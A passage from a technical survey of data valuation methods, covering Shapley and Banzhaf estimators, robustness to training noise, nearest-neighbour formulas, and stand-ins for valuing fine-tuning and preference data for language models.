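When the items are training examples, researchers call such a surrogate a datamodel. To build one, they train models on many random subsets of the training data, record an output of each model, and regress that output on which examples were present. They often add a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. The penalty makes a fit possible even with fewer models than examples, but it also makes the coefficients differ somewhat from the Banzhaf values. Li shows that semivalues correspond to a family of datamodels, all of which can be fitted to the same set of samples. ContextCite fits the same kind of surrogate to credit the parts of a prompt.

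A different weighting gives the Shapley values. The constant must equal the utility of the empty set, the coefficients must add up to the gain from the empty set to the full set, and each subset of size s gets a weight proportional to

1 / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. In the three-item example, the subsets of one and two items all have the same weight, and the best coefficients that add up to 1 are again 1/3 each. In general, the weights favour very small and very large subsets. For 1,000 items, all the subsets of size 1 together count about 250 times as much as all those of size 500.

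Kernel SHAP solves this regression on a sample of subsets. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published it in 2017 to explain individual predictions, with the input features (such as a patient's age or blood pressure) as the items. Regression can also estimate other semivalues. Tian and colleagues describe a version by Weida Li and Yaoliang Yu that chooses weights by subset size to match the semivalue. But Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that such extensions have generally failed to beat direct sampling. Two evaluations determine the sum of the Shapley values, but for most other semivalues the sum is unknown and adds another source of error. Witter and colleagues also note that Kernel SHAP's estimates are biased when it uses only a sample of subsets, and that earlier attempts to remove the bias made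 the estimates much noisier.

### Choosing the subsets more carefully

Stratified sampling groups an item's marginal contributions by subset size, estimates the average of each group separately, and combines the averages. The estimate is most precise when more samples go to the sizes where contributions vary more. In the three-item example, A's contribution varies only at size 1, where it is zero if B is present and 2/3 if C is. One sample is enough for each of the other two sizes, and the rest can go to size 1. The variance is then about a ninth of what random orders give for the same number of contributions. Part of this gain is lost in practice, because a contribution sampled on its own takes two evaluations, while one sampled within an order takes one.

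Nobody knows in advance how widely contributions spread at each subset size. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a two-stage procedure that uses some of the samples to estimate this spread and allocates the rest accordingly. Wu and colleagues approximate the spread for training data with a formula that decreases with subset size. They prove that with the best allocation the variance is never higher than that of permutation sampling, but the number of samples their method needs to guarantee a given error grows at the same rate as for permutation sampling, up to a logarithmic factor. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) finds that the guarantee for its own stratified method is tighter than Hoeffding's bound once the number of samples exceeds (n + 1)²/4, where n is the number of items. This threshold is about 30 for ten documents and about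 250,000 for a thousand training examples.

Another approach evaluates a subset together with its complement, the items left out. The Shapley value of an item is a weighted average of the complementary contribution v(S) − v(everything outside S) over the subsets S that contain the item, with the same weights as in the usual formula. For A, the complementary contributions are −1/3 for {A}, 1/3 for {A, B}, 1/3 for {A, C} and 1 for the full set, and their weighted average is again 1/3. A single pair of evaluations gives every item a sample, because the same difference with its sign reversed counts for the items outside S. Pairing also works for the Banzhaf value and any other semivalue whose weights are the same for subsets of size s and n − 1 − s.

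Storing results also reduces the number of evaluations. For ten documents, 1,000 random orders call for 10,000 evaluations, but there are only 1,024 different subsets, so a program that stores each result needs at most 1,024. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to models whose prediction for a test point depends on only a few training examples, such as the point's nearest neighbours or the examples in one leaf of a decision tree. If only ten examples affect a prediction, only the 1,024 subsets of those ten need to be evaluated. The paper's sampling method trains the model once on each distinct subset, however often that subset is drawn, and reuses the result for all the test points it affects. The saving depends on the model, because in a densely connected neural network any training example may influence any prediction.

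### The best estimators of 2025 and 2026

Recent estimators combine a surrogate with sampling. Because the Shapley value is linear, for any surrogate f of the utility v, the value under v equals the value under f plus the value under the remainder, v − f. Witter and colleagues fit f to the evaluated subsets, compute its Shapley values exactly, and estimate only the remainder's values by sampling. The estimates are noisier when f is further from v, but they remain unbiased because a surrogate is never corrected with the same subsets used to fit it. The surrogate need not be linear, because fast algorithms exist for computing the Shapley values of decision trees.

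The tests of the method used eight datasets, with a model's input features as the items and a budget of 40 evaluations per item. The table shows the squared error of the estimates relative to the size of the true values, averaged over the datasets. Leverage SHAP, the strongest earlier method, is a version of Kernel SHAP that chooses its subsets according to how much each could influence the fit.

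| Estimator | Average squared error | Compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 11 times |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 6.5 times |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 3.4 times |
| Linear surrogate plus sampling | 0.00054 | 4 times |
| Tree surrogate plus sampling | 0.00014 | 1 |

The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so the method would need roughly eleven times as many evaluations to match the tree surrogate. The test probably favors the trees, though. For datasets with 30 or more features, the true values could be computed only because the model under study was itself a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The tree surrogate also needs enough evaluations to fit, and Kernel SHAP was more accurate when there were very few.

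*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of these estimators have the same main source of error, which depends only on how they sample subsets and how well a surrogate matches the utility. Some estimators fit the surrogate explicitly, while in others, such as those that average separately by subset size, it is implicit in the arithmetic. The paper's estimator, EASE, chooses both the sampling and the surrogate to reduce this error. It uses a fifth of the budget for a trial round to find the subset sizes where the surrogate fits worst, then samples those sizes more heavily.

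Two of the six main tests of EASE valued training data. The items were the 50 American states, each supplying 500 census records, and the task was to predict whether people in Pennsylvania earned more than $50,000 a year. Computing exact values for 50 items was infeasible, so error was measured against another estimator's result from 200,000 training runs. EASE had the lowest error over most of the budget range, which ran up to 200 evaluations per item, or 10,000 training runs. Its lead was especially clear on these two tests and on one with images. It was smaller on the other three, where a simple linear surrogate already captured most of the utility.

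Neither group valued thousands of individual training examples, which would take tens of thousands of training runs even at 40 evaluations per example. They also measured error as if each subset had one fixed utility, but training the same neural network twice on the same data usually gives different scores.

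## Why do repeated runs disagree about which items are valuable?

Two training runs of a neural network on the same subset usually score differently because each run starts from random weights and takes the examples in random batches. Scores also vary when a language model samples its answers. Wang and Jia give each subset S a single utility v(S), defined as its expected performance over this randomness, so each training run is a noisy measurement of v(S).

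Two people who value the same dataset can disagree because they sampled different subsets, or because their training runs turned out differently on the same subsets. appliedAI's research summary *variance reduced data shapley* distinguishes stratified sampling, which reduces the error from the choice of subsets, from Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value, which address noise in the utility. With ten items, evaluating all 1,024 subsets removes the sampling error, but each utility still contains training noise. With many items, each sampled subset brings a new training run, so the noise averages out, but the error it causes shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

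Suppose accuracy varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such measurements, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with an average Shapley value of 0.04 points, the noise in a single marginal contribution is about 18 times that average. Permutation sampling needs 5,000 orders, or five million training runs, to reduce the noise to a quarter of the average value.

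### Small effects in large subsets

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* explains why an item's effect shrinks as the subset grows. When k owners have pooled datasets of similar size, one more dataset makes up only 1/(k + 1) of the pool, so it can shift the pool's composition only by about that fraction. The paper shows that if the utility changes smoothly with the composition, the marginal contribution is roughly c/k, where c measures how the new dataset differs from the others in ways that affect the utility. If c is 5 percentage points, the dataset adds about 0.5 points to a pool of ten others and 0.005 points to a pool of 1,000. Training noise of 0.7 points is comparable to the first effect and 140 times the second.

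The Shapley value gives these subset sizes equal weight. With 1,000 owners, under the c/k rule, about half of a dataset's value comes from joining 23 or fewer others, which is about 2% of the possible sizes. If training noise is equally large at every size, the other 98% of sizes contribute half of the signal and nearly all of the noise. Beta Shapley moves weight towards small subsets, where a contribution is easier to distinguish from noise.

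Kwon and Zou support this choice with a theorem about a different kind of noise. Their models train deterministically, and the randomness comes from which other points happen to be in the dataset. They fix one item and consider its average marginal contribution to subsets of j − 1 other points, drawn from a dataset of n points. For large n, the variance of this average is about

j² ζ₁ / n

where ζ₁ is the variance in the item's expected contribution that is due to any single one of the other points. They argue that the ratio of signal to noise should fall as subsets grow, since the average contribution shrinks while j² increases. The argument has a gap, because ζ₁ also depends on j and may shrink too. The theorem also covers only sizes that grow more slowly than √n, and √n is about 22 for a dataset of 500 points. Their simulations are more direct evidence. In simulated regression and classification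 data with 500 points, the ratio generally fell as subsets grew.

Wang and Jia point out that the Beta Shapley experiments used deterministic models such as logistic regression and so did not test whether the method is robust to training noise.

### Five training seeds on CIFAR-10

Wang and Jia tested the effect of training noise using 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They flipped 10% of the labels and used a small convolutional network. For each valuation method, they drew 50,000 subsets and trained five models on each subset, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the batches. The five resulting sets of values for each method could differ only because of training noise.

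Wang and Jia compared the sets of values from five runs by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. For leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images in any top group, up to the top half of the ranking, stayed there in all five runs, and the same was true of bottom groups. Five random rankings would keep about 6% of the top half in place, so these two methods did little better than chance. Among 20 images that Wang and Jia examined closely, the Shapley values of the five mislabelled ones overlapped heavily with those of the 15 others, so the values did not separate good images from bad.

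The difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf results partly reflects how the values were estimated. Fifty thousand subsets make up 25 random orders of 2,000 images, so permutation sampling averages 25 marginal contributions for each image. The Banzhaf estimator instead takes the average utility of the roughly 25,000 subsets that contain an image and subtracts the average of the roughly 25,000 that don't. If the noise is independent between training runs, it affects the Banzhaf estimates about 30 times less. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators, and say they chose the best known one for each method. Estimators that reuse every evaluation for every item, such as the one by Kolpaczki and colleagues, might reduce the difference.

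The 0.856 also doesn't measure how close the estimates were to the true Banzhaf values. All five runs used the same subsets, so any error from the choice of subsets was repeated in each run and could have made the rankings agree more.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia introduced the safety margin to compare valuation methods without depending on an estimator. It measures how much noise a method can tolerate before it reverses the order of two clearly different items.

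Suppose that item i is better than item j by at least τ at every subset size, meaning that for each s from 0 to n − 2, the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over all subsets S of s other items is at least τ. Noise changes some or all of the 2ⁿ utilities, and its size is the Euclidean length of the vector of changes. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change that can make i's value equal to or lower than j's.

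Wang and Jia prove three results:

- The safety margin of the leave-one-out value is τ, regardless of the number of items.
- The safety margin of the Shapley value is τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, s)), where the sum runs over s from 0 to n − 2.
- The safety margin of the Banzhaf value is τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue.

Some methods rank items less consistently than others because their comparisons depend heavily on a few utilities. Under leave-one-out, the order of i and j depends only on the utilities of the full set without i and the full set without j, so changes in these two can reverse it. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight when comparing two of n items, but only one subset of the other items has size 0 and only one has size n − 2. With 20 items, each of these two subsets carries 1/19 of the weight, as much as all 48,620 subsets of size 9 together. Small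 changes in the utilities at these two sizes can therefore shift the result a lot. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, so no single subset has this much influence.

The table shows the margins for 20 items and τ = 1. The three results don't cover Beta(16,1), the version of Beta Shapley that strongly favours small subsets, but its margin follows from Wang and Jia's general formula.

| Rule | Safety margin | Noise per utility that the margin covers |
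|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.001 |
| Beta(16,1) | about 2.1 | 0.002 |
| Shapley | about 13 | 0.013 |
| Banzhaf | 512 | 0.5 |

The last column is needed because the noise vector also gets longer as items are added. If each utility has noise with standard deviation σ, the vector is typically σ × √(2ⁿ) long, which is 1,024σ for 20 items. The Banzhaf margin of 512 exceeds this when σ is below 0.5, or half the gap between the two items. With 30 items, the margin is 16,384 and the typical noise is 32,768σ, so the limit is again half the gap. The Banzhaf margin therefore grows in proportion to the noise, while the Shapley margin shrinks relative to it.

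(All the published margins are too large by a factor of √2, because the proof counts only one of the two utilities that change in each comparison. For leave-one-out, raising one utility by 1/2 and lowering the other by 1/2 is enough to produce a tie, and the length of that change is about 0.71. The error is the same for every semivalue, so the comparison between them still holds.)

### How much the guarantee is worth

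The safety margin is a worst-case guarantee, based on the assumption that noise might push every utility in the most damaging direction. Wang and Jia defend this assumption because the actual noise is hard to describe. Even for a one-variable linear regression with random starting weights, they could not derive a usable formula for the noise's effect on the ranking. But they also list the assumption as a limitation when the source of the noise is known.

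A worst-case guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Wang and Jia prove that noise adds at most a fixed amount to the error of their Banzhaf estimator, however many subsets it samples, and they describe this amount as small. For noise with standard deviation σ, it is about 2σ. If σ is 0.5 percentage points, the amount is one percentage point, or 25 times the average item value in the earlier example.

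Independent noise is much less harmful because it partly cancels out. With ten items and one training run for each of the 1,024 subsets, the error in an item's value has a standard deviation of 1.4σ for leave-one-out, 0.22σ for Shapley and 0.06σ for Banzhaf. The three methods rank in the same order on safety margin.

The safety margin also assumes the same gap τ at every subset size, whereas Kwon and Zou found that good and bad points differ much more in small subsets. Beta(16,1) and its mirror image, Beta(1,16), have the same safety margin, although the first was twice as good at finding mislabelled points in Kwon and Zou's tests. Whether Banzhaf or Beta Shapley is more robust to noise therefore depends on how quickly the gap between items shrinks as subsets grow, which the safety margin doesn't account for.

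In 2023, Li and Yu found in experiments that the Banzhaf value was not always the most robust choice. They compared it with weighted Banzhaf values, which include each of the other items with a fixed probability that need not be 1/2. They showed that the most robust semivalue is a weighted Banzhaf value under a noise model they call Kronecker noise. Their method can fit this model to measured training noise and then predict which weighting will be most stable.

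A ranking can be stable across runs without identifying valuable examples. Alphabetical order, for instance, is the same in every run. *SCARV* (2026) studies rankings for text data with many near-duplicates. One of its methods makes rankings more stable by pooling the scores of similar examples, but stability could remain high even when the examples were grouped at random. The study used scores that take little compute, such as an example's training loss, instead of Shapley values, but the problem does not depend on how the scores are computed.

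Unstable rankings are sometimes harmless. Items A and B in the three-item example have equal values, so noise alone decides which ranks higher, and the order doesn't matter. Instability matters when it changes a decision, for example when mislabelled images rank among the good ones.

### Averaging over training seeds

The most direct remedy is to train several times on each subset and average the results. With k runs, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √k. Wang and Jia tested this on 200 points from the CPU dataset and 500 images from CIFAR-10, comparing each method's ranking with its own ranking from 50 runs per subset. Over a wide range of k, the Banzhaf ranking was closer to its 50-run reference than the other methods' rankings were to theirs, and the difference was largest when the noise was greatest.

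Averaging scores across seeds also made rankings more consistent in *SCARV*. In its main test, the rank correlation between two single-seed rankings was 0.788 on average. Averaging the scores from five seeds raised it to 0.947, and taking their median raised it to 0.916. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the best way of combining seeds raised the correlation from 0.893 to 0.975. Removing near-duplicates before ranking gave a lower correlation, 0.735. Pooling the scores of similar examples beat the best seed-only method in most settings with one or two seeds, but in none with three or more.

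These gains are close to what a standard formula from psychological testing predicts. If two single-run rankings have correlation r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages of k runs as

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

For r = 0.788 and k = 5, the formula predicts 0.949, and the observed value is 0.947. The formula is only a rough guide because it strictly applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations. For the CIFAR-10 experiment, it suggests that five seeds would raise the Shapley value's correlation from 0.038 to only about 0.16, and that reaching the Banzhaf value's 0.856 would take about 150 seeds, or 7.5 million training runs.

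When the number of training runs is limited, they are usually better used on new subsets than on repeats. Let V be the variance between subsets and σ² the variance between runs on the same subset. With T runs in total and k runs per subset, the variance of an average is (kV + σ²)/T, which is lowest when k is 1, because a new subset reduces both kinds of error while a repeat reduces only the training noise. Repeats make sense when there are few distinct subsets, as with leave-one-out or a prompt with a handful of documents, or when the training noise must be measured separately. Storing and reusing results saves evaluations when there are few items, but it also reuses the noise in each stored utility, so sampling more orders no longer averages that noise out.

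Fixing the random seed makes a valuation repeatable but does not remove the noise. Another seed would still give a different ranking.

### When the other data could have been different

Even if training is deterministic and every subset is evaluated, an item's value depends on the rest of the dataset. The same hospital record may have different values among this year's records and next year's. *Uncertainty Quantification of Data Shapley via Statistical Inference* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives confidence intervals for this kind of uncertainty.

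The paper uses the theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. A U-statistic is the average of some function over all subsets of a given size from a random sample. For example, the usual estimate of a variance is the average, over all pairs of observations, of half their squared difference. An item's average marginal contribution to subsets of size s is also a U-statistic, with the marginal contribution as the function, and the Shapley value is the average of n such statistics, one for each size from 0 to n − 1. Because the subsets grow with the dataset, the argument needs a later extension called infinite-order U-statistics. The paper shows that the usual sampling estimate of the Shapley value approximately follows a normal distribution in large datasets. A 95% confidence interval is then the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

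The standard error must also be estimated, and the paper gives two algorithms for this. Double Monte Carlo becomes more accurate with more samples, but it takes more computation than Pick-and-Freeze, which is less accurate. In a data market, a seller could use the interval to see how much a record's value might change if the rest of the dataset were replaced with other records from the same population. A buyer could use it to judge whether a price is reasonable. The interval does not cover training noise, because the theory assumes that each dataset has one fixed utility.

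*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* considers the case where each owner supplies only a random sample of their data, such as 500 patient records per request. Every new set of samples gives different Shapley values, so an owner's value has a mean and a variance. The basic method draws a fresh sample from every owner, estimates the Shapley values for those samples by permutation sampling, and repeats this many times. The average of these estimates approximates the mean, and their spread approximates the variance. The spread overestimates the variance when each repetition uses few permutations, because it then includes permutation-sampling error.

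The paper's experiments vary the number of rounds and the number of orders per round separately. In one, records of white wines were divided among ten owners by alcohol content and used to train a model that predicts quality. With 200 rounds, going from 100 to 1,000 orders per round reduced the variance of the estimated mean by only 41%. Permutation error alone would have fallen by 90%, so much of the variance came from the random samples of data. On a synthetic dataset, the same change reduced the variance by 89%, so almost all of it was permutation error. Only the wine results support the paper's conclusion that data sampling is the dominant source of variance. The paper bases this conclusion on the consistent drop in variance as rounds are added, but each round also draws new orders, so more rounds reduce both kinds of error.

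Fresh samples may be expensive, so the paper also tests drawing one pool of records per owner and resampling from it in every round. With a limit of 2,500 wine records, the basic method could run only four rounds. Resampling allowed 50 rounds from the same records and reduced the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of about ten. Going from 50 to 200 rounds, with 1,000 orders each, didn't reduce it further, because the remaining variance came mostly from which records had entered the pools, and resampling can't change that.

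## Can training items be valued without retraining the model?

Even the best estimators described so far used up to 10,000 training runs to value 50 items, which is impractical when a single run takes days. Researchers avoid retraining in three ways, each of which changes what the scores mean. Exact formulas exist for a few simple models, mainly nearest-neighbour classifiers, and they measure an item's value to that simple model. Stand-ins for a fine-tuned language model take less compute, but the scores measure an item's value to the stand-in. In-Run Data Shapley divides the improvement from one particular training run among the training items.

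### An exact formula for nearest neighbours

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new point by a vote of the K training points closest to it. Its only training is storing the data, but permutation sampling would still have to sort the points again for every subset. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) found in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* that a single sort is enough to compute every point's exact Shapley value.

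The utility of a subset for one validation point is the number of correct labels among the subset's K nearest members to that point, divided by K. The N training points are numbered from nearest to farthest from the validation point, and c(i) is 1 if point i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. The derivation compares each point i with point i + 1.

The difference between the Shapley values of points i and i + 1 is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {i + 1}), where S is a random subset of the other N − 2 points and every size of S is equally likely. Points i and i + 1 are adjacent in the ranking by distance, so either would take the same place when added to S. If S contains K or more nearer points, neither gets a vote and v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {i + 1}) is zero. If S contains fewer than K nearer points, either one gets a vote and displaces the same point, if any, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {i + 1})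 is (c(i) − c(i + 1))/K.

It remains to find how often S contains fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer points. Drawing S in this way is the same as shuffling the other points together with a marker and taking everything ahead of the marker. The number of nearer points ahead of the marker is equally likely to be any of the i numbers from 0 to i − 1, and min(K, i) of these are below K. This gives the recursion

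φ(i) = φ(i + 1) + [ (c(i) − c(i + 1)) / K ] × [ min(K, i) / i ]

The recursion starts from the farthest point, which gets a vote only when it joins a subset with fewer than K members. If N is at least K, this happens with probability K/N, and its vote adds c(N)/K, so φ(N) = c(N)/N.

Suppose there are five training points, K is 2, and the labels from nearest to farthest are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The values are

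- φ(5) = 0
- φ(4) = 0 + 1/2 × 2/4 = 1/4
- φ(3) = 1/4 − 1/2 × 2/3 = −1/12
- φ(2) = −1/12 + 1/2 × 2/2 = 5/12
- φ(1) = 5/12 + 0 = 5/12

The values add up to the utility of the full set, which is 1 because the two nearest points both have the right label. Point 3 has no vote when all five points are present, so its leave-one-out value is zero. Its Shapley value is negative because it votes for the wrong label in subsets that lack point 1 or point 2.

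Point 5 also has a wrong label, but its value is zero. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, trace this kind of result to the utility function, which divides by K even when the subset has fewer than K points. A missing vote then counts the same as a wrong one, so adding a wrong vote to such a small subset doesn't lower its utility. They instead divide by the number of votes cast and give the empty set the accuracy of a random guess. The table compares the two versions on the five points, assuming two possible labels.

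| Point | Label | Leave-one-out | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 2 | right | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 3 | wrong | 0 | −0.083 | −0.258 |
| 4 | right | 0 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 5 | wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.175 |

The corrected values add up to 0.5, the improvement over guessing, and both mislabelled points now have clearly negative values. In Wang and Jia's tests, the corrected version was better than the original at finding mislabelled points on most datasets, and it is just as fast.

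Because Shapley values are linear, we can compute them separately for each validation point and average the results. The computing time per validation point grows as N log N because the training points must be sorted. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to ten million training points, and the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than a Monte Carlo baseline. They also prove that setting the values of distant points to zero causes an error of at most ε if the formula still covers the nearest 1/ε points (or the nearest K, if that is more). For an error of at most 0.01, the nearest 100 points are enough when K is 100 or less. A search method that finds close points without sorting the whole dataset made the calculation another 4.6 times faster on ten million Flickr images, but the exact method was faster when the error limit was strict.

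The shortcut also works for unweighted regression, in which the prediction is the average of the neighbours' values. If nearer neighbours get heavier votes, the exact method of Jia and colleagues takes time proportional to Nᴷ, or 10¹⁵ steps for 1,000 points and K = 5. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) develops faster methods for this case and reports that scores from weighted votes can be a better guide to data quality. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) instead lets every training point within a fixed distance vote, which makes the computing time linear in N. It also addresses the privacy problem that publishing one person's score may reveal something about other people's data, since the score depends on that data.

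People can still use the formula with a neural network by applying it to the network's internal representations of the examples. The resulting values are exact for a nearest-neighbour classifier built on those representations, but they are not necessarily good estimates for the network itself.

### Restricting the calculation to the relevant examples

For models without such a formula, the Local Shapley method of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, evaluates only subsets of the examples that can influence a given prediction. These examples, called the support set, depend on the type of model. In a decision tree, they are the training examples that reach the same parent node as the validation point. In a graph neural network, which passes information between linked nodes, they are the nodes within a certain number of links of the validation node. For a deep neural network, the method uses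 the examples nearest to the validation point in the network's internal representation.

Suppose 100 validation points each have ten relevant training examples. Valuing every example separately takes about a million training runs. Training only once on each subset, and using that model to value all ten examples, reduces this to 102,400. If the validation points fall into 20 groups, each with its own ten relevant examples, only about 20,500 different subsets remain. Yang and colleagues prove that no correct algorithm can train on fewer subsets. The number of subsets still doubles with every example added to a support set, so 30 relevant examples would mean about a billion subsets and require sampling.

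The local values equal the ordinary Shapley values only if the examples outside the support set never matter. This holds for nearest neighbours with a fixed distance threshold, because a point beyond the threshold never votes, but it does not hold for the K nearest neighbours. In the five-point example, taking the two nearest points as the support set gives each of them a value of 1/2 and all the others zero, including the mislabelled point 3, whose ordinary Shapley value is negative.

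Yang and colleagues bound the error by half the total amount by which examples outside the support set could change an item's marginal contribution. The half appears because an outside example affects the item only when it comes before it, which happens in half of all orders. The error may be large for densely connected networks. A larger support set reduces it but takes more training runs.

### Stand-ins for a fine-tuned language model

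Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) introduces FreeShap, which keeps permutation sampling but replaces each fine-tuning run with a kernel regression. The kernel is a table of similarities between examples, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. The similarity of two examples is the dot product of the model's gradients on them, where a gradient lists how much the output would change if each parameter changed slightly. Two examples are similar if a small training step on one would also change the output for the other.

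The program computes the table once. For any subset S, the predicted outputs on the validation examples T are then

K(T, S) × [ K(S, S) + γI ]⁻¹ × Y(S)

where K(T, S) holds the similarities between validation and training examples, K(S, S) those among the training examples, Y(S) the training labels, and γ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With a single training example whose similarity to itself is 1 and to the validation example 0.8, and with γ = 0.01, the prediction is 0.8/1.01, or about 0.792 times the label. Adding an exact copy raises this only to 0.796. The stand-in therefore reproduces the effect in the three-item example, where a copy adds almost nothing once the original is present.

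Evaluating a subset now requires solving a set of linear equations instead of fine-tuning a model. Solving them directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) studies approximations that reduce this computation by keeping only the strongest patterns in the table or by building it from selected columns.

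The scores measure an item's value to the kernel regression. They should best match its value to the fine-tuned model when fine-tuning changes the parameters little, because the table uses gradients from the model before fine-tuning. In 2026, Tian and colleagues used FreeShap to select fine-tuning data for BERT, an older language model, and for Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. They say this matches the largest scale they know of in related work.

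An earlier proposal, *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values* (2023), uses a simpler model as the stand-in and trains it on the large model's representations of the data. It estimates each item's value by sampling within smaller portions of the data, removes the items that harm the simple model, and fine-tunes the large model on the rest. This works only if the same items harm both models.

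### Adding up models trained on single sources

A different shortcut exists for preference data, which consists of prompts with two responses, one marked as better. Companies use such data to align a language model, which means making its answers more like those people prefer. In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) value whole sources of preference data instead of single examples. With nine sources, the ordinary method needs an aligned model for each of the 511 non-empty subsets. Their method trains nine models, one per source, and calculates what the other 502 would do.

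The calculation relies on how a family of alignment methods works. These methods, which include Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), learn how far to raise or lower the probability of each response relative to a starting model. Tamine and colleagues prove that if training finds the exact optimum, the adjustment learned from a source does not depend on the starting model. If we train on one source after another, the adjustments to the log-probabilities simply add up, and the order makes no difference. For a response y to a prompt x,

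log π_S(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + Σ [ log πᵢ(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ] + a constant for the prompt

where π₀ is the starting model, πᵢ is the model trained on source i alone, π_S is the model trained on all the sources in S, and the sum runs over those sources. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect which response comes out ahead.

For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give responses P and Q. Training on one source doubles the odds of P, and training on another divides them by three. The formula predicts that a model trained on both would give P odds of 2 to 3, making Q more likely. Researchers use a related idea in language model arithmetic, where they combine the output probabilities of several models to steer the generated text.

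Real training stops short of the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested the formula on models from four families (SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5). They trained models on subsets of three, six and nine sources in three different orders, then checked how closely the formula predicted the gap in log-probability between the better and the worse response. Their benchmark was the average difference between models trained on the same sources in the same order but with different random seeds. In every case, the formula's error and the effect of changing the order were each at most twice this benchmark.

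This is encouraging, but noise from different seeds can be enough to change rankings, and the formula's error may be up to twice as large as that noise. The calculation also uses each of the nine models for 256 of the 512 subsets, so an unlucky training run for one source affects half of the utilities.

The formula also describes training on the sources one after another rather than on a pooled dataset. Under the theory, a second copy of a source moves the model by the same amount as the first. But if a pooled dataset consisted of that source alone, adding a second copy would not change the optimum. The values the method gives redundant sources can therefore differ from their effect when a developer trains on all the data together.

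Tamine and colleagues then computed Shapley values for the nine sources. For each prompt, they generated a fixed list of candidate answers, used the formula to find the most probable one for every subset of sources, and scored these choices with three reward models (models trained to rate answers). The three sets of values were broadly similar. Two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out under one reward model, while most sources derived from the FLAN collection had values near zero. The formula does not give the probability of each next word, so the method cannot generate text and can only compare complete answers that already exist.

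### Crediting each step of one training run

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss (the model's error) on each example in a small batch, then moves the parameters a short distance against the sum of the gradients. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, value the examples in each step separately and add up each example's values across steps.

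Let w be the parameters before a step, η the learning rate (which sets the length of the step), g(z) the gradient of the loss on training example z, and ℓ the loss on a validation example. The utility of a subset S of the batch is the drop in validation loss if the step had used only S:

v(S) = ℓ(w) − ℓ( w − η Σ g(z) )

where the sum runs over the examples in S. The utility of the whole run is the sum of these utilities over all the steps. By linearity, an example's value for the run is the sum of its values for the steps, and it is zero for every step whose batch did not include it.

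Wang and colleagues define the utility with the opposite sign, as the loss after the step minus the loss before it, so a helpful example has a negative value in their formulas. In their experiments, however, "negative" data are harmful. In the formulas here, a positive value always means the example reduced the validation loss.

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 subsets, and training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, so computing v(S) directly is infeasible. But each step is so short that the validation loss changes almost in a straight line. To a first approximation,

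v(S) ≈ η Σ g(val) · g(z)

where g(val) is the gradient on the validation example. This utility is additive, so an example's Shapley value is just its own term, η g(val) · g(z). It is positive if the training example and the validation example pull the parameters in similar directions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a validation gradient of (2, 1), an example with gradient (1, 1) gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while an example with gradient (−1, 1) gets 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1.

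This score was already known as TracIn-Ideal, a measure of how training examples influence a model. The new result is that it equals the Shapley value of the approximate utility.

Because the approximation is additive, it ignores interactions within a batch. A second-order approximation includes them:

φ(z) ≈ η g(val) · g(z) − (η²/2) g(z) · H Σ g(j)

where the sum runs over the whole batch and H is the Hessian of the validation loss, a table that describes how its slope changes as the parameters move. The overlap between two examples reduces their joint effect, and the Shapley value charges half of the reduction to each, just as it split the overlap between A and B in the three-item example.

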